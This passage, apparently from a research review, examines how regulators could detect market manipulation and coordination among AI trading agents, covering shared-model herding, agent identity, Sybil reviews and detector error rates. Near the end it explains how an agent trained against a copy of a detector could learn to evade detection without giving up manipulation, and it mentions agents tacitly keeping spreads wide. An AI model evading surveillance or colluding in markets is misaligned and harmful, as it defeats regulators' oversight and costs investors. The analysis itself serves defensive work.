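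Brokers already keep much of the permission data. Chmiel (2026), in *Claude Powers Nine of Ten Broker AI Agents*, sorts recent services by whether an agent can only view the account, draft orders for the customer to approve, or trade on its own in a separate account. Interactive Brokers, a large US broker, holds each draft in a dedicated tab until the customer approves and submits it, according to Finance Magnates' *Interactive Brokers Opens Accounts to Claude*, so it should be able to tell orders drafted by an agent from ones the customer wrote.

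Crypto records may eventually include similar details. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain that includes identity checks and spending limits for agents. In early 2026, the standard was still a draft with limited use.

Messages would be the hardest records to collect. Two agents might talk on a public network, on a company's platform or on a server that one of their owners controls. No single organisation would normally hold all four kinds of data, and combining them would raise stronger privacy objections than the CAT does. Messages can also become too short to interpret, like the single symbols in Agrawal and colleagues' auctions, although the graph would still show who sent them and when.

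A message link doesn't prove that the message changed anyone's trading. In October 2026, Fayaz and colleagues ran 200 agents with simulated money and live share prices for seven trading days, and recorded every post that each agent received before it acted. The agents worked in groups of ten, and most groups could communicate. Seeing a new post from a group member made an agent 7 percentage points more likely to reuse a phrase of at least eight words from the post, but had no detectable effect on the agent's trades that morning.

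Some trading rules spread through these groups, but they took one to four trading days to reach nearly every member. Looking only for trades made minutes after a message would miss this kind of influence. A window of several days would catch it but would also include many more coincidental trades.

### Agents that act alike without talking

The same experiment included groups whose members could not communicate. All 50 agents that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, whether or not they could communicate, and 46 bought them on the first day. Five agents that had no contact with anyone bought at the same price in the same second.

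The matching second is a little less surprising because the agents could start work up to 40 minutes before the market opened, and orders placed in advance would be carried out together at the opening. All the agents also had the same instructions and delegated research to assistants that ran on a common set of models, so Opus may not have been the only reason they agreed.

Sharing a model doesn't always have such a strong effect. Of ten isolated agents that used a DeepSeek model, only five bought TSMC. Excluding an index fund available to all agents, pairs of these agents had on average 14% of their portfolios in common, compared with 30% to 40% in the DeepSeek groups that could communicate. *Machine Spirits* (2026) also reports that agents using the same model made clearly different price forecasts, although they coordinated to some extent during bubbles.

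Agents on different models can act alike too. Ross, So and colleagues (*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, 2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its value, then compared what remained. It was more similar among more capable models, and having the same developer made no significant difference. The result is suggestive at best because the study covered only seven models.

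In a large crowd, independent quirks cancel out, but shared ones don't. Let σ² be the variance of one agent's remaining trading, ρ the average correlation between two agents, and N the number of agents:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of about 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010. A thousand such agents would still have a variance of about 0.010, compared with 0.00002 if they were independent. The review *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a similar finding from a prediction market, where ten AI forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

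There is much less evidence from real accounts. *Your Next Toxic Flow Might Be Artificial* (Koltsova, 2026) describes dealing desks at retail brokers that noticed the "same timing, same size, same reaction to price" in accounts with no apparent connection. Koltsova attributes many of these patterns to AI agents. But she is a marketing specialist, and her article names no broker and gives no data on the accounts, so it is better treated as an unconfirmed lead.

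The conditions for such patterns exist. Chmiel reports that at least ten retail brokers and trading platforms connected agents to customers' accounts in the first half of 2026, and nine of the ten launches mentioned Claude. The count is of products rather than trades, and many of the products also accept other models.

Central banks are still gathering evidence on the herding that Breeden warned about in June. *Project Logos* (2026), run by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank, will compare language-model portfolio managers with ones that follow fixed rules. The project was still under way in June and had not published results.

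### Why a co-trading network would flag them

Suppose two strangers give the same model similar instructions. Their accounts each buy the same stock on 20 of the year's 250 trading days, and 15 of those days match. If each account chose its days at random, they would share 1.6 days on average. In a market with 10,000 accounts, the strict test described earlier links any pair that shares at least 12 days, so it would link these two. If thousands of customers used the model in this way, they could form one huge cluster.

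The test would correctly find that the accounts don't trade independently, but this wouldn't show that their owners had planned it. Some lawful services make accounts trade together by design. According to Finance Magnates' *Retail Investors Put $27 Million Into Claude Trading Portfolio After 19% Gain*, investors put about $27 million into copying the trades of a single portfolio that uses Claude. Their accounts would buy and sell the same assets at about the same time.

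A better comparison is with agents that use the same model but have no contact. In Fayaz and colleagues' experiment, two isolated agents in the same group ordered the same stock in the same direction on 11% of mornings, compared with 21% for agents that could communicate. An investigator who compared the 21% with zero would attribute all of it to communication, although about half would probably have happened anyway. It is also uncertain whether communication caused the other half, because the researchers ran only one group for each combination of model and communication method.

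A regulator would find this comparison difficult in a real market because it would need to know which model each account used and roughly what instructions the owner had given, and trading records contain neither. It could sometimes ask brokers for the model's name. It could also run its own isolated agents on the day's news and check whether they made the same trades as the suspicious cluster. If they did, the shared model would be a plausible explanation, though the owners might still have an agreement that their agents never needed to act on.

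Other links between accounts could distinguish a real scheme from unrelated accounts grouped with it. If forty agents run by a token issuer used the same model as ten thousand agents run by strangers, a co-trading network might put them all in one cluster. The issuer's accounts would also trade with each other and perhaps share a funder, while the strangers' accounts would mostly trade with accounts outside the cluster.

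### Harm without manipulation

Agents that act alike can improve a market when they are right about an asset's value. Ross and colleagues simulated an asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The more language-model agents they mixed in with noise traders, the closer the price stayed to the true value, because the agents all bought when the price was too low and sold when it was too high.

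The researchers then added eight false comments to every agent's information in each round, all saying that the agents' estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high and that the agents should trade on a lower figure. In a market with only language-model agents, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its level in a market with only noise traders. Between 42% and 68% of orders pushed the price in the right direction, depending on the model, compared with all orders when the comments were neutral.

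This test was severe because every agent received the same false comments in every round and each simulated market contained only one language model. Real customers would read a wider range of news, and some would override their agents. Because all the agents received the same bad information, the damage doesn't come from the shared model alone.

If thousands of real agents sold a sound company's shares because of one false report, the price could collapse without any manipulation by their owners, who would have had no agreement and taken real risks. Someone who planted the report to profit from the fall might well be a manipulator, but a co-trading network would flag the agents' accounts instead, since the manipulator might have traded only once, days earlier.

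A regulator could watch for this kind of harm without identifying a culprit, by measuring how much of a stock's trading comes from accounts that move together and treating a high figure as a warning about the stock. Preventing the harm may be harder. Using models from more developers might not help if, as Ross and colleagues found, similarity depends more on capability than on who made the model. They also point out that each user has a reason to choose the most capable model, even if the market would be safer with more variety.

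## When accounts do not stand for separate people

The identifiable-holder assumption is that an investigator can trace every account to a legally responsible person and that different people decide separately. AI agents can make either part false. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes two tasks this creates for the law. Thin identification ties each of an agent's actions to a human principal, much as banks' identity checks tie payments to people. Thick identification distinguishes one agent from another, so that a ban or penalty falls on the agent that did the harm. This second task is harder because software has no body and its owner can copy, merge or delete it.

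| What happens | What an investigator finds | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| One person runs thousands of agents | Thousands of accounts | Evidence of a shared owner |
| One vendor or model directs many people's accounts | Thousands of genuine customers | Whoever chose the trades |
| An owner copies, deletes or restarts an agent | An account whose agent has gone | A link between the old agent and the new one |
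| An agent holds a wallet with no known principal | A wallet address | Any person at all |

### One person behind thousands of agents

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, not a market, but for a few days in early 2026 outsiders could compare its accounts with a list of their owners. According to *Hacking Moltbook*, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a database key in the code the site sent to every visitor's browser. Moltbook hadn't set up access rules, so the key opened the whole database. The site advertised 1.5 million registered agents, but the database listed only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. A short program could register millions more agents, and Moltbook didn't check that an "agent" was an AI. The number of people could be even lower than 17,000, because the list contained email addresses and social media names, and one person can have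 several.

Investigators without an owner table have to look for signs of common control. *Agents in the Wild* used a public archive covering 27,270 agents over nine days. To compare the times at which two agents were active, the researchers divided each day into ten-minute windows and calculated the Jaccard similarity:

similarity = windows in which both agents were active ÷ windows in which at least one was active

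The pair mentioned earlier, active together in 61 of 64 windows, scored 0.953. In all, 160 pairs scored above 0.5. The researchers also searched for names that differed only in the number at the end and found 301 clusters, the largest with 141 numbered versions of "coalition_node_". They also looked for identical posts and for agents that replied to themselves. One command to create a crypto token appeared 2,411 times under 136 names. About 13.7% of agents showed at least one of the four signs, but only 20 agents showed three or more.

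Owners can easily avoid these signs, for example by choosing unrelated names. The signs are also sometimes misleading, because the similarity score is not corrected for chance. Two independent agents that are each active in 70% of windows would score about 0.54 on average, enough to count as a pair. Nobody has published a check of these clusters against the owner table, and Wiz deleted its copy of the data.

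*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) presents stronger evidence for a group of four accounts that wrote 32% of all comments, almost all of them on 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Li concludes that one person ran all four. However, each account's comments were more varied than usual. Li accepts that this could mean several operators or one operator using many different prompts.

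In a regulated market, investigators can manage the problem of one person running thousands of agents. Robinhood's agents, for example, trade from accounts that belong to identified customers, so an investigator can merge each customer's agents before drawing the graph. On a blockchain, the investigator has to rely on funding links, closed clusters and matching trading times instead. Investigators also need to work quickly, since *MoltGraph* (2026), a dataset of activity on Moltbook, shows that many episodes of coordination lasted less than a day.

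Even a correct owner table doesn't prove who acted. Wiz also found the secret tokens that agents used to log in, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* points out that anyone with a token could post as that agent. If someone stole a trading agent's token, the thief's orders would appear under the owner's name.

### Tracing fake reviewers by their money

ERC-8004 is a protocol that gives AI agents a public identity on a blockchain and lets other users rate them. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and soon spread to BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base, where transactions are cheaper. By 13 May, the registries on the three blockchains held 173,473 identities, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that few led to a working agent.

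The protocol prevents owners from rating their own agents, but it checks only the wallet address. An owner can send a little money to a new wallet and post a review from there. To find such reviewers, Xiong and colleagues traced their funding:

1. For each reviewer's wallet, find the address that first sent it the coin needed to pay transaction fees.
2. Find the address that first funded that one, and continue back to the start of the chain.
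3. Group all reviewers whose chains lead to the same starting address, including reviewers on different blockchains.

The researchers treated reviewers in these groups as Sybil accounts.

| Blockchain | Reviewers | Share of reviewers flagged | Share of feedback from flagged reviewers | Rated agents with no other feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BSC | 76 | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
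| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

On BSC, about 45 wallets wrote nearly all the feedback. Faking a review typically cost 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base.

The true shares may be lower, because the method could group strangers who withdrew money from the same exchange's ordinary wallet, although it ignores funding from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain. The evidence against the largest groups is stronger, because their members went through long lists of agents, giving the same scores and labels.

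### Many customers, one vendor

A vendor could sell a trading agent to 5,000 people with accounts at several brokers. If it changed the agent's instructions one night, all 5,000 accounts could buy shares in the same small company the next morning. The vendor's founder, who had bought shares in that company a month earlier, could then sell them at the higher price.

Every account has a real owner who passed an identity check and is risking their own money, so merging accounts by owner would leave 5,000 separate nodes. A co-trading network would put the accounts in one cluster, but their owners would know nothing about the plan. They could still name the vendor. An investigator could then compare the time of the vendor's update with the times of the orders, and check whether the vendor's staff had traded the shares.

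The case is different if the company only supplied a general-purpose model and the customers wrote their own instructions. The customers' trades might still match, but nobody at the company would have chosen the stock.

One owner with many wallets can be hard to distinguish from one vendor with many customers, as in the ERC-8004 registry. Among the registry's BSC agents with a usable description, 91% advertised trading services, and two nearly identical templates accounted for 85%. Ownership looked widely spread, with the top 1% of wallets holding only 12% of agents. Thousands of people may have used the same two products, or a few people may have created thousands of wallets.

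Merging accounts by who registered them can also produce errors. On Base, a wallet linked to a platform called Nookplot registered 6,975 identities and passed all but 66 of them to different addresses. Treating the wallet as the owner would have combined thousands of holders into one.

### Copied, deleted and restarted agents

Suppose an exchange bans an agent for manipulating a token. The agent's owner copies its instructions and memory into a new agent with a new name and wallet, then deletes the old agent. The new agent behaves the same way but has a clean record.

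*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) describes a scenario in which a developer replaces a banned "Model A" with "Model A.1" after changing 1% of its parameters. No accepted standard defines how much an agent must change before it counts as a new one. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) notes that there is also no reliable way to tell apart thousands of agents with the same structure. If 50 customers have copies of the banned agent, removing one copy leaves 49 that may behave the same way.

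An account that stops posting isn't suspicious for that reason alone. Of 629 Moltbook agents that seemed to run on their own in the first days of Li's study, 474 never posted again, probably because their owners had been experimenting and lost interest.

Deleting an agent that traded through a broker makes little difference to thin identification, because the customer's ID stays the same and the regulator can still penalise the owner. On a blockchain, an investigator could look for money moving from the old wallet to the new one, or compare the two wallets' trading histories. The company that hosted the agent may also have kept its files for a limited time.

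An agent's identity can also change owners. ERC-8004 identities are tokens that people can sell, so a buyer could acquire an agent's name and good ratings and use them for something else. The blockchain records the date of the sale, so an investigator can separate the two owners' conduct, but a customer who looks only at the average rating would miss the change.

### Wallets with no known principal

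Xiong and colleagues couldn't identify who held 3,200 agent identities in one BSC wallet or 2,500 in an Ethereum wallet. The holders could be legitimate platforms. But a trading agent can also operate from a wallet that nobody has publicly claimed, because it needs only the private key. The agent's creator could put it on a rented server, fund it through a service that hides the money's source, and never contact it again.

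Such an agent must still pay for resources, above all computing power, which Arbel and colleagues emphasise every agent needs. An investigator could follow payments from the wallet to a hosting company or model provider, which might know who opened the account. This method is becoming less reliable as software becomes able to pay for services one request at a time. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected records of 66 million payments made from March to August 2026 through x402, a protocol for automatic payments between programs. The typical payment was one cent. If a provider accepts these payments without requiring an account, an investigator may be unable to trace the agent beyond its wallet.

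Regulators could still ask exchanges to refuse deposits from the wallet, which would make it harder to turn the profits into ordinary money even if nobody learned who had created the agent.

### When the controller didn't choose the conduct

Finding the controller doesn't always settle who is to blame. Arbel and colleagues point out that agents make countless decisions that no human reviews, and that this is the purpose of delegating to them. Compare three instructions that Dana might give an agent in her own brokerage account:

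- "Keep this token's volume high." The agent trades between her accounts. Dana chose the result.
- "Earn as many trading rebates as you can." The agent finds that trading between her accounts is the cheapest way. Dana didn't ask for this, but she could have foreseen it.
- "Grow my savings." The agent learns to keep a wide spread alongside a competitor's agent. Dana neither chose this nor had much reason to expect it.

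A regulator would find Dana equally quickly in all three cases, so better identity records wouldn't help distinguish the cases. The unclaimed wallet presents the opposite problem, because its creator may have planned everything yet remain unknown.

The timing of an agent's posts sometimes suggests whether a person intervened. Many Moltbook agents ran on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, and decided each time whether to post. Li measured how regular each agent's posts were with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours have the same average but give about 1.4. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were classed as autonomous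 and 54.8% as influenced by humans.

To check the method, Li used a 44-hour shutdown after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li argues that people who were actively using their agents returned first. But Li also attributes a later rise in regular posting to scheduled agents resuming without their owners' help, which contradicts the first explanation. The measure would be even less reliable for trading agents, because an agent that reacts to news will trade at irregular times with no human involved.

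Idowu and colleagues call the wider difficulty the attribution problem. In a human cartel, investigators can trace decisions to particular people. An audit of AI agents may find that prices were too high without establishing which agent, component or stage of training was responsible. A firm might then be penalised for behaviour it never programmed.

The attribution problem weakens one of the best tools against human cartels, immunity for the first member who confesses. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a European price cartel. Two learning traders would have no agreement to confess, and neither would their owners.

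Responsibility can also be divided among so many contributors that none of them seems to be at fault, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands". A model developer, a vendor, a data supplier and a customer might each have contributed to one bad trade. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) cites two answers from the economists Hadfield and Koh, who suggest either tying every agent to a legally responsible human or making the agent a legal person with assets that a court can seize. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no country had a liability framework for autonomous agents by April.

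### Identifiers tied to a principal

Four proposed repairs would help with different parts of the problem:

| Repair | One person, many agents | One vendor, many customers | Copied or restarted agent | Wallet with no known principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier tied to a principal | Yes | No | Partly | Only where venues require it |
| Activity logs | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Registration by brokers | No | Yes | Partly | No |
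| Reputation that costs money to fake | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving each agent a verifiable identifier and a credential that expires, covers only certain actions and can't be transferred by the agent. In a market, this could work as follows:

1. A broker or another issuer checks the owner's identity and gives the agent a credential.
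2. The agent signs each order with a secret key linked to the credential.
3. The exchange checks the signature and rejects orders without a valid one.
4. The issuer checks the agent again when its owner changes it or the model behind it.

An exchange could then merge all of one person's agents, even if each had its own wallet. It could still trace a restarted agent to the same owner, though the new identifier might not show that the agent was a copy of the old one. The 5,000 customers of a single vendor would still look like independent principals unless the credential also named the vendor. A credential in a relative's name would cause the same problem as a brokerage account in a relative's name.

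*Binding Agent ID* (2025) argues that existing schemes can show that an agent is valid without proving that a liable person authorised its actions. Someone could also replace the code behind a valid identifier. The Singapore document suggests tying credentials to a trusted computing environment, so a stolen credential wouldn't work elsewhere.

Requiring credentials poses a serious privacy risk, because one identifier could link everything a person's agents do. Issuers could reduce this risk by giving exchanges a pseudonym and releasing the person's name only on a legal request. Openness is harder to preserve, because a market that requires credentials excludes anyone who can't or won't get one. Unidentified agents can also move to a market that doesn't require credentials.

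The technology is also unfinished. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to know whether such systems would work at scale. *AI Identity* found no technical standard that covered the whole chain when one agent delegates work to another. Reid and colleagues also list agent identity standards among the remaining gaps.

Arbel and colleagues go further and propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI agents run. It could hold property and be sued, and every action on its behalf would need its digital certificate. They argue that the agents in charge would protect its money by sharing control only with agents that had the same goals, while badly run A-corps would go broke. Copies that shared a certificate would then share a budget that a regulator could fine. The argument is speculative, since it depends on how future agents would compete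 for resources. A human owner could also withdraw the profits before a fine arrived, as people already do with shell companies.

### Activity logs

With logs, an investigator could tell Dana's three instructions apart. FINRA's 2026 oversight report, as summarised in Shumaker's *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services*, recommends that brokers record prompts and outputs and track model versions. For agents that can carry out transactions, it also recommends narrow permissions, a record of every action and human approval before execution. According to Mondaq's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI*, FINRA has warned that an agent's many steps can make its behaviour hard to reconstruct. Idowu and colleagues would also record messages between agents and changes to their memory.

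With these records, an investigator could see whether forty accounts had received the same instruction to trade with each other, or whether a vendor's update came just before 5,000 purchases. Logs could also show that a new agent had started with a deleted agent's memory. But the owner could delete the logs along with the agent, so an independent party would have to keep a copy. This is a particular problem for outside agents, which Robinhood says it doesn't monitor.

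A central store of logs would contain people's financial plans and firms' trading strategies, which a breach could expose. Moltbook's breach exposed 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which included working credentials for other companies' services. Logs also need careful reading, since several models in the pricing experiments wrote about retaliation but never retaliated. Logs cannot help with an unclaimed wallet, because an investigator has nobody to request them from.

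### Registration by brokers

A broker could record the vendor, model and version of every agent that a customer connects, and attach a code identifying them to each order. *Law at the Speed of AI* reports that Hadfield has proposed registration for autonomous agents in general. In markets, registration would extend existing European requirements for investment firms' own algorithms to customers' agents.

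Registration would help most when one vendor directs many accounts. A regulator could draw one graph grouped by owner and another grouped by vendor, and the 5,000 purchases would stand out in the second. The codes would have to record more than the model, because most of the broker launches that Chmiel counted mentioned Claude, and a code for the model alone would group many unrelated customers together.

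Registering agents would reduce privacy only slightly, because brokers already know their customers, although regulators would learn which software each person used. The effect on openness would be worse, because the paperwork could favour large vendors over customers who write their own agents. A customer could also evade registration by passing an unregistered agent's orders through a registered one. Registration would add little when one person runs many agents in their own name, since the customer ID already connects them, and it wouldn't cover markets without brokers.

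### Reputation that costs money to fake

Anduin, which Ramji and colleagues published in November 2026, rates service providers in a way that makes extra wallets almost useless. It doesn't try to find out who owns each wallet.

Suppose Dana's agent has paid a weather service $4 and is considering a news service that it has never used. Two other customers have used both. Lee paid each service $8, and Kim paid each $1. Anduin treats these payments as pipes that can carry only so much trust, and offers three ways to add it up:

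| Rating | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Basic flow | All trust must pass through Dana's $4 payment | 4 |
| Sum | Lee and Kim each get a separate copy of the $4 limit, so Lee adds 4 and Kim adds 1 | 5 |
| Amplified flow | Lee and Kim share the two copies, so up to 8 can pass through | 8 |

Now suppose that the news service is fake and its owner creates 1,000 wallets to pay it. Those payments cost only transaction fees, because the money returns to the owner. But they don't affect Dana's rating unless the wallets also pay the weather service, which keeps the money. If they pay the weather service $10 in total, the fake service's rating can't exceed 10, however many wallets the owner uses, because all the false trust has to pass through those payments. Ramji and colleagues proved this limit for all three ratings.

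The test of the ratings covered 813 buyers who had spent a combined $41,331 in 90 days and then tried a new provider. Making a fake provider the top recommendation for every buyer would cost $8,259 with amplified flow, or 20% of what they had spent. It would cost $358, about 1/23 as much, with a standard method that counts how many similar customers used a provider. The two methods predicted which new provider a buyer would choose almost equally well, with 22.8% of first recommendations correct for amplified flow and 23.2% for the standard method.

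The protection is weaker against a narrower attack. An attacker could reach the top of the largest buyer's list for only $291, although that buyer had spent $12,612. Getting into every buyer's top 25 would cost $554. Whether these sums deter anyone depends on how much a fake provider could earn.

The proof also assumes that the attacker doesn't own any service the buyer already uses. Someone who ran a genuine weather service and a fake news service could get the money back. New buyers have no payments from which to calculate a rating, and new providers have no rating until a connected customer tries them. If several agents share a wallet, the system mixes up their histories.

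Anduin uses payments that are already public, so it requires no names and anyone can take part. An agent that sells services loses its rating if it restarts under a new identity, so it has less reason to restart. Anduin lets a buyer judge a provider whose principal is unknown, but it can't help a regulator find that principal. It also can't detect shared decisions. If 5,000 customers' agents chose the same provider because they ran on the same model, Anduin would treat their payments as 5,000 separate endorsements.

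The same idea would be difficult to apply to trading volume. A fake customer who buys an unwanted weather report loses the whole payment, but a fake trader who buys shares from an honest stranger can resell them, so creating the false volume costs only the spread, the fees and any fall in the price.

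## How reliable a flag is

To decide how far to trust a flag, a regulator needs to know how often the detector misses manipulators and how often it flags honest accounts. Measuring these error rates requires accounts whose conduct is already known. Trading records rarely provide this, because manipulators hide common ownership and nobody records intent. Court cases establish what happened for only a few accounts, usually years later. Most researchers, including Sirolly and colleagues in their work on Polymarket, have had no proven wash trades to test their detectors on.

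### Substitutes for known cases

Invented cases are the easiest substitute to produce, but they make a detector look better than it is when its own designers write them, as Cao and colleagues did. *ReguSim* (2026), a test of how well language models follow trading rules, uses a formula to label trades. In its basic wash-trading template, one trader alternates two buys with two sells, and the program labels the last two of every four trades as wash trades. A detector could do well by learning each trade's position in the group of four, without any information about who owned the accounts.

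Enforcement cases are real, but they include only the manipulation that regulators managed to find and prove. A detector trained on them may learn to find only the kinds of manipulation that regulators already catch. The other accounts are also a poor sample of honest ones, since some may belong to manipulators nobody has caught. Researchers count a flag on one of these accounts as a false alarm, so the detector's measured precision may be too low. *Velocity- and Regime-Aware Detection of Intraday Options Market Manipulation, with Explainable Attribution* (2026), which uses enforcement records from two jurisdictions, focuses on catching the known cases and treats its precision figures with caution.

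Money transfers can provide far more cases, such as the groups of Polymarket wallets that seemed to share an owner. But they reveal only owners whose transfers link their wallets, so a detector may catch a smaller share of more careful owners. Some linked wallets may also belong to unrelated people. *Early-Buyer Groups and Fast-Wallet Teams on a Bonding-Curve Launchpad* (2026), a study of Pump.fun, calls each group it finds "a hypothesis about coordination".

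In a simulated market, researchers know what they told every trader to do, but the manipulators use only the schemes that their designers imagined or that their training happened to produce.

### The Mt. Gox records

Mt. Gox was the largest bitcoin exchange of its time. When it collapsed in 2014, hackers leaked its internal records, which contained a trader ID for both sides of every trade. Aloosh and Li (2023), in *Direct Evidence of Bitcoin Wash Trading*, searched these records for trades with the same ID on both sides. The records from June 2011 to May 2013 contained 115,275 such trades, which made up 2.1% of all trades and 1.4% of volume. On some days they made up as much as 60% of volume.

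These labels are unusually reliable, but they cover only the most obvious wash trades. Mt. Gox let one person open several accounts, so Aloosh and Li treat 1.4% as a lower bound. They also tried Victor and Weintraud's volume matching, which found few additional wash trades. This could mean there were few to find, since people who could trade with themselves under one ID had little reason to set up a circle of accounts.

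The leak also let researchers check tests that use only public data. They apply these tests to exchanges that keep account records private, looking for statistical patterns that honest trading should show.

| Test | Expected in honest trading | Self-trades | Other trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| First digits of trade sizes | Small deviation from a standard pattern (Benford's law) | 69.7 | 7.9 |
| Round trade sizes | More common than nearby sizes | In 1 of 12 comparisons | In 12 of 12 |
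| Trading volume | Small distance from a log-normal curve | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Sudden shifts in volume | Few per month | 7.3 | 0 |
| Largest trades | Tail exponent between 1 and 2 | 1.6–1.9 | 2.1–2.7 |

The first four tests distinguished self-trades from other trades in the expected direction. The fifth gave the wrong answer, because the self-trades fell within the range that should indicate honest trading and the other trades fell outside it. Even the useful tests describe a large set of trades and can't show whether a particular trade was a wash trade.

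Scoring an account-level detector against the Mt. Gox labels would also be misleading. Self-trades are trivial to find if the records include IDs, so the catch rate would look too high. If the detector found a wash trade between two accounts with a hidden common owner, it would count as a false alarm. Mt. Gox also faced little competition, so it had less reason to inflate its volume than later exchanges did.

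### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a detector with low error rates can produce mostly false alarms if manipulators are rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million accounts, or 0.1%, manipulate the market. A detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

- True flags: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- False flags: 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990
- Precision: 900 ÷ 10,890 = 8.3%

About 11 of every 12 flagged accounts are honest. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal this, because a program that flagged nobody would still classify about 99.9% of accounts correctly. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) therefore recommends measuring precision (the share of flagged accounts that are manipulators) and recall (the share of manipulators caught).

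Precision also varies by market. On Mt. Gox, 2.9% of trader IDs had traded with themselves. If 2.9% of the million accounts were manipulators, the same detector would have a precision of 73%.

A regulator could estimate precision by investigating a random sample of flagged accounts. Estimating how many manipulators the detector missed is much harder. In the first example, it missed 100, who are among 989,110 unflagged accounts, or about one in 9,900. Investigators who checked 1,000 of those accounts at random would probably find none.

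### Adding a second kind of evidence

The value of a flag depends on how much more often a detector flags manipulators than honest accounts:

odds after the flag = odds before × (catch rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The odds that an account is dishonest start at 1 to 999. A flag from the first detector multiplies them by 0.90 ÷ 0.01, or 90, to about 1 to 11. If a second test has the same error rates and is independent of the first, a flag from it multiplies the odds by 90 again, to about 8 to 1. Independence here means that an honest account flagged by the first test is no more likely than any other honest account to be flagged by the second.

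Suppose the first test finds accounts that trade at the same times, and the second checks whether they share a funder. Strangers whose agents use the same model may well trade at the same times, but they have no particular reason to share a funder, so the second test should clear most of them.

Suppose the second test looks for accounts with similar order sizes. A shared model could explain both the timing and the sizes. If a shared model caused 80% of the first test's false flags, and all of those accounts also failed the second test, 7,992 honest accounts would remain flagged. About 20 of the other falsely flagged accounts would also fail the second test, at the usual rate of 1%.

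| Accounts flagged | Manipulators | Honest accounts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the first test | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| By both, if the tests are independent | 810 | 100 | 89% |
| By both, if most false flags share a cause | 810 | 8,012 | 9% |

In the last case, the second test loses 90 manipulators and barely improves precision. Stricter corrections for the number of pairs tested wouldn't solve this, because they remove coincidences due to chance, and the coincidences here have a real but innocent cause.

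*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes how one false post could set off several alarms. If many agents read the post and follow nearly identical rules, their genuine orders can resemble a deliberate attempt to start a price trend, inflate volume or move a benchmark price. A regulator might count three warnings as three pieces of evidence, although all came from the same post. The study tested its attacks on past data in a single order book and didn't model how the agents' own trades would affect prices, so the size of this problem in a real market is unknown.

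### When traders adapt

Error rates can change once manipulators learn what a detector looks for. The wash trading that Sirolly and colleagues detected on Polymarket fell below 5% of weekly volume in mid-2025. They suggest that Polymarket may have taken effective action, or that wash traders may have begun leaving positions open or trading with other accounts too, which would have made them harder to detect.

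The proportion of volume from wallets that both bought and sold shares fell at about the same time, which is some evidence that the decline was real. If wash traders had only found new partners, their buying and selling should have kept that proportion high. But it would also have fallen if they had begun to hold their shares until the result, or if many ordinary bettors had joined. The rebound in October shows that at least some trading still matched the old pattern, but not how much wash trading had changed form.

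AI trading agents could adapt to detection faster than people. A human manipulator may be penalized once, years after the trades, while an agent trained in a simulator with a copy of the detector could be penalized millions of times, each time becoming less likely to repeat the trade. If the agent's owner subtracts fines from its reward, training discourages whatever leads to fines, so the agent may learn to avoid detection without giving up manipulation, even if the owner doesn't intend this.

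An AI trading agent might learn much more slowly in a live market, because fines are rare and investigators don't announce every alert. Software that blocks orders before they reach the market gives faster feedback, especially if it explains each rejection.

*Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (2026), a theoretical study of money laundering, finds that offenders can profit from learning to evade a fixed threshold for as long as it stays in place. It suggests acting on early signals, before offenders have time to adapt. This is difficult in market surveillance because early signals are usually weaker, and a small rise in false alarms would sharply reduce precision.

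*TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) ran two automated searches for ways to profit from spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and then cancelling them. Both searches found strategies that the researchers' written rules missed. A detector trained on data caught all 2,400 sessions they tested, but it also flagged 15% of the sessions of a large, honest market maker. The searches covered only one family of strategies, and the detector didn't change in response. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to do the searching, it refused in all 240 rounds.

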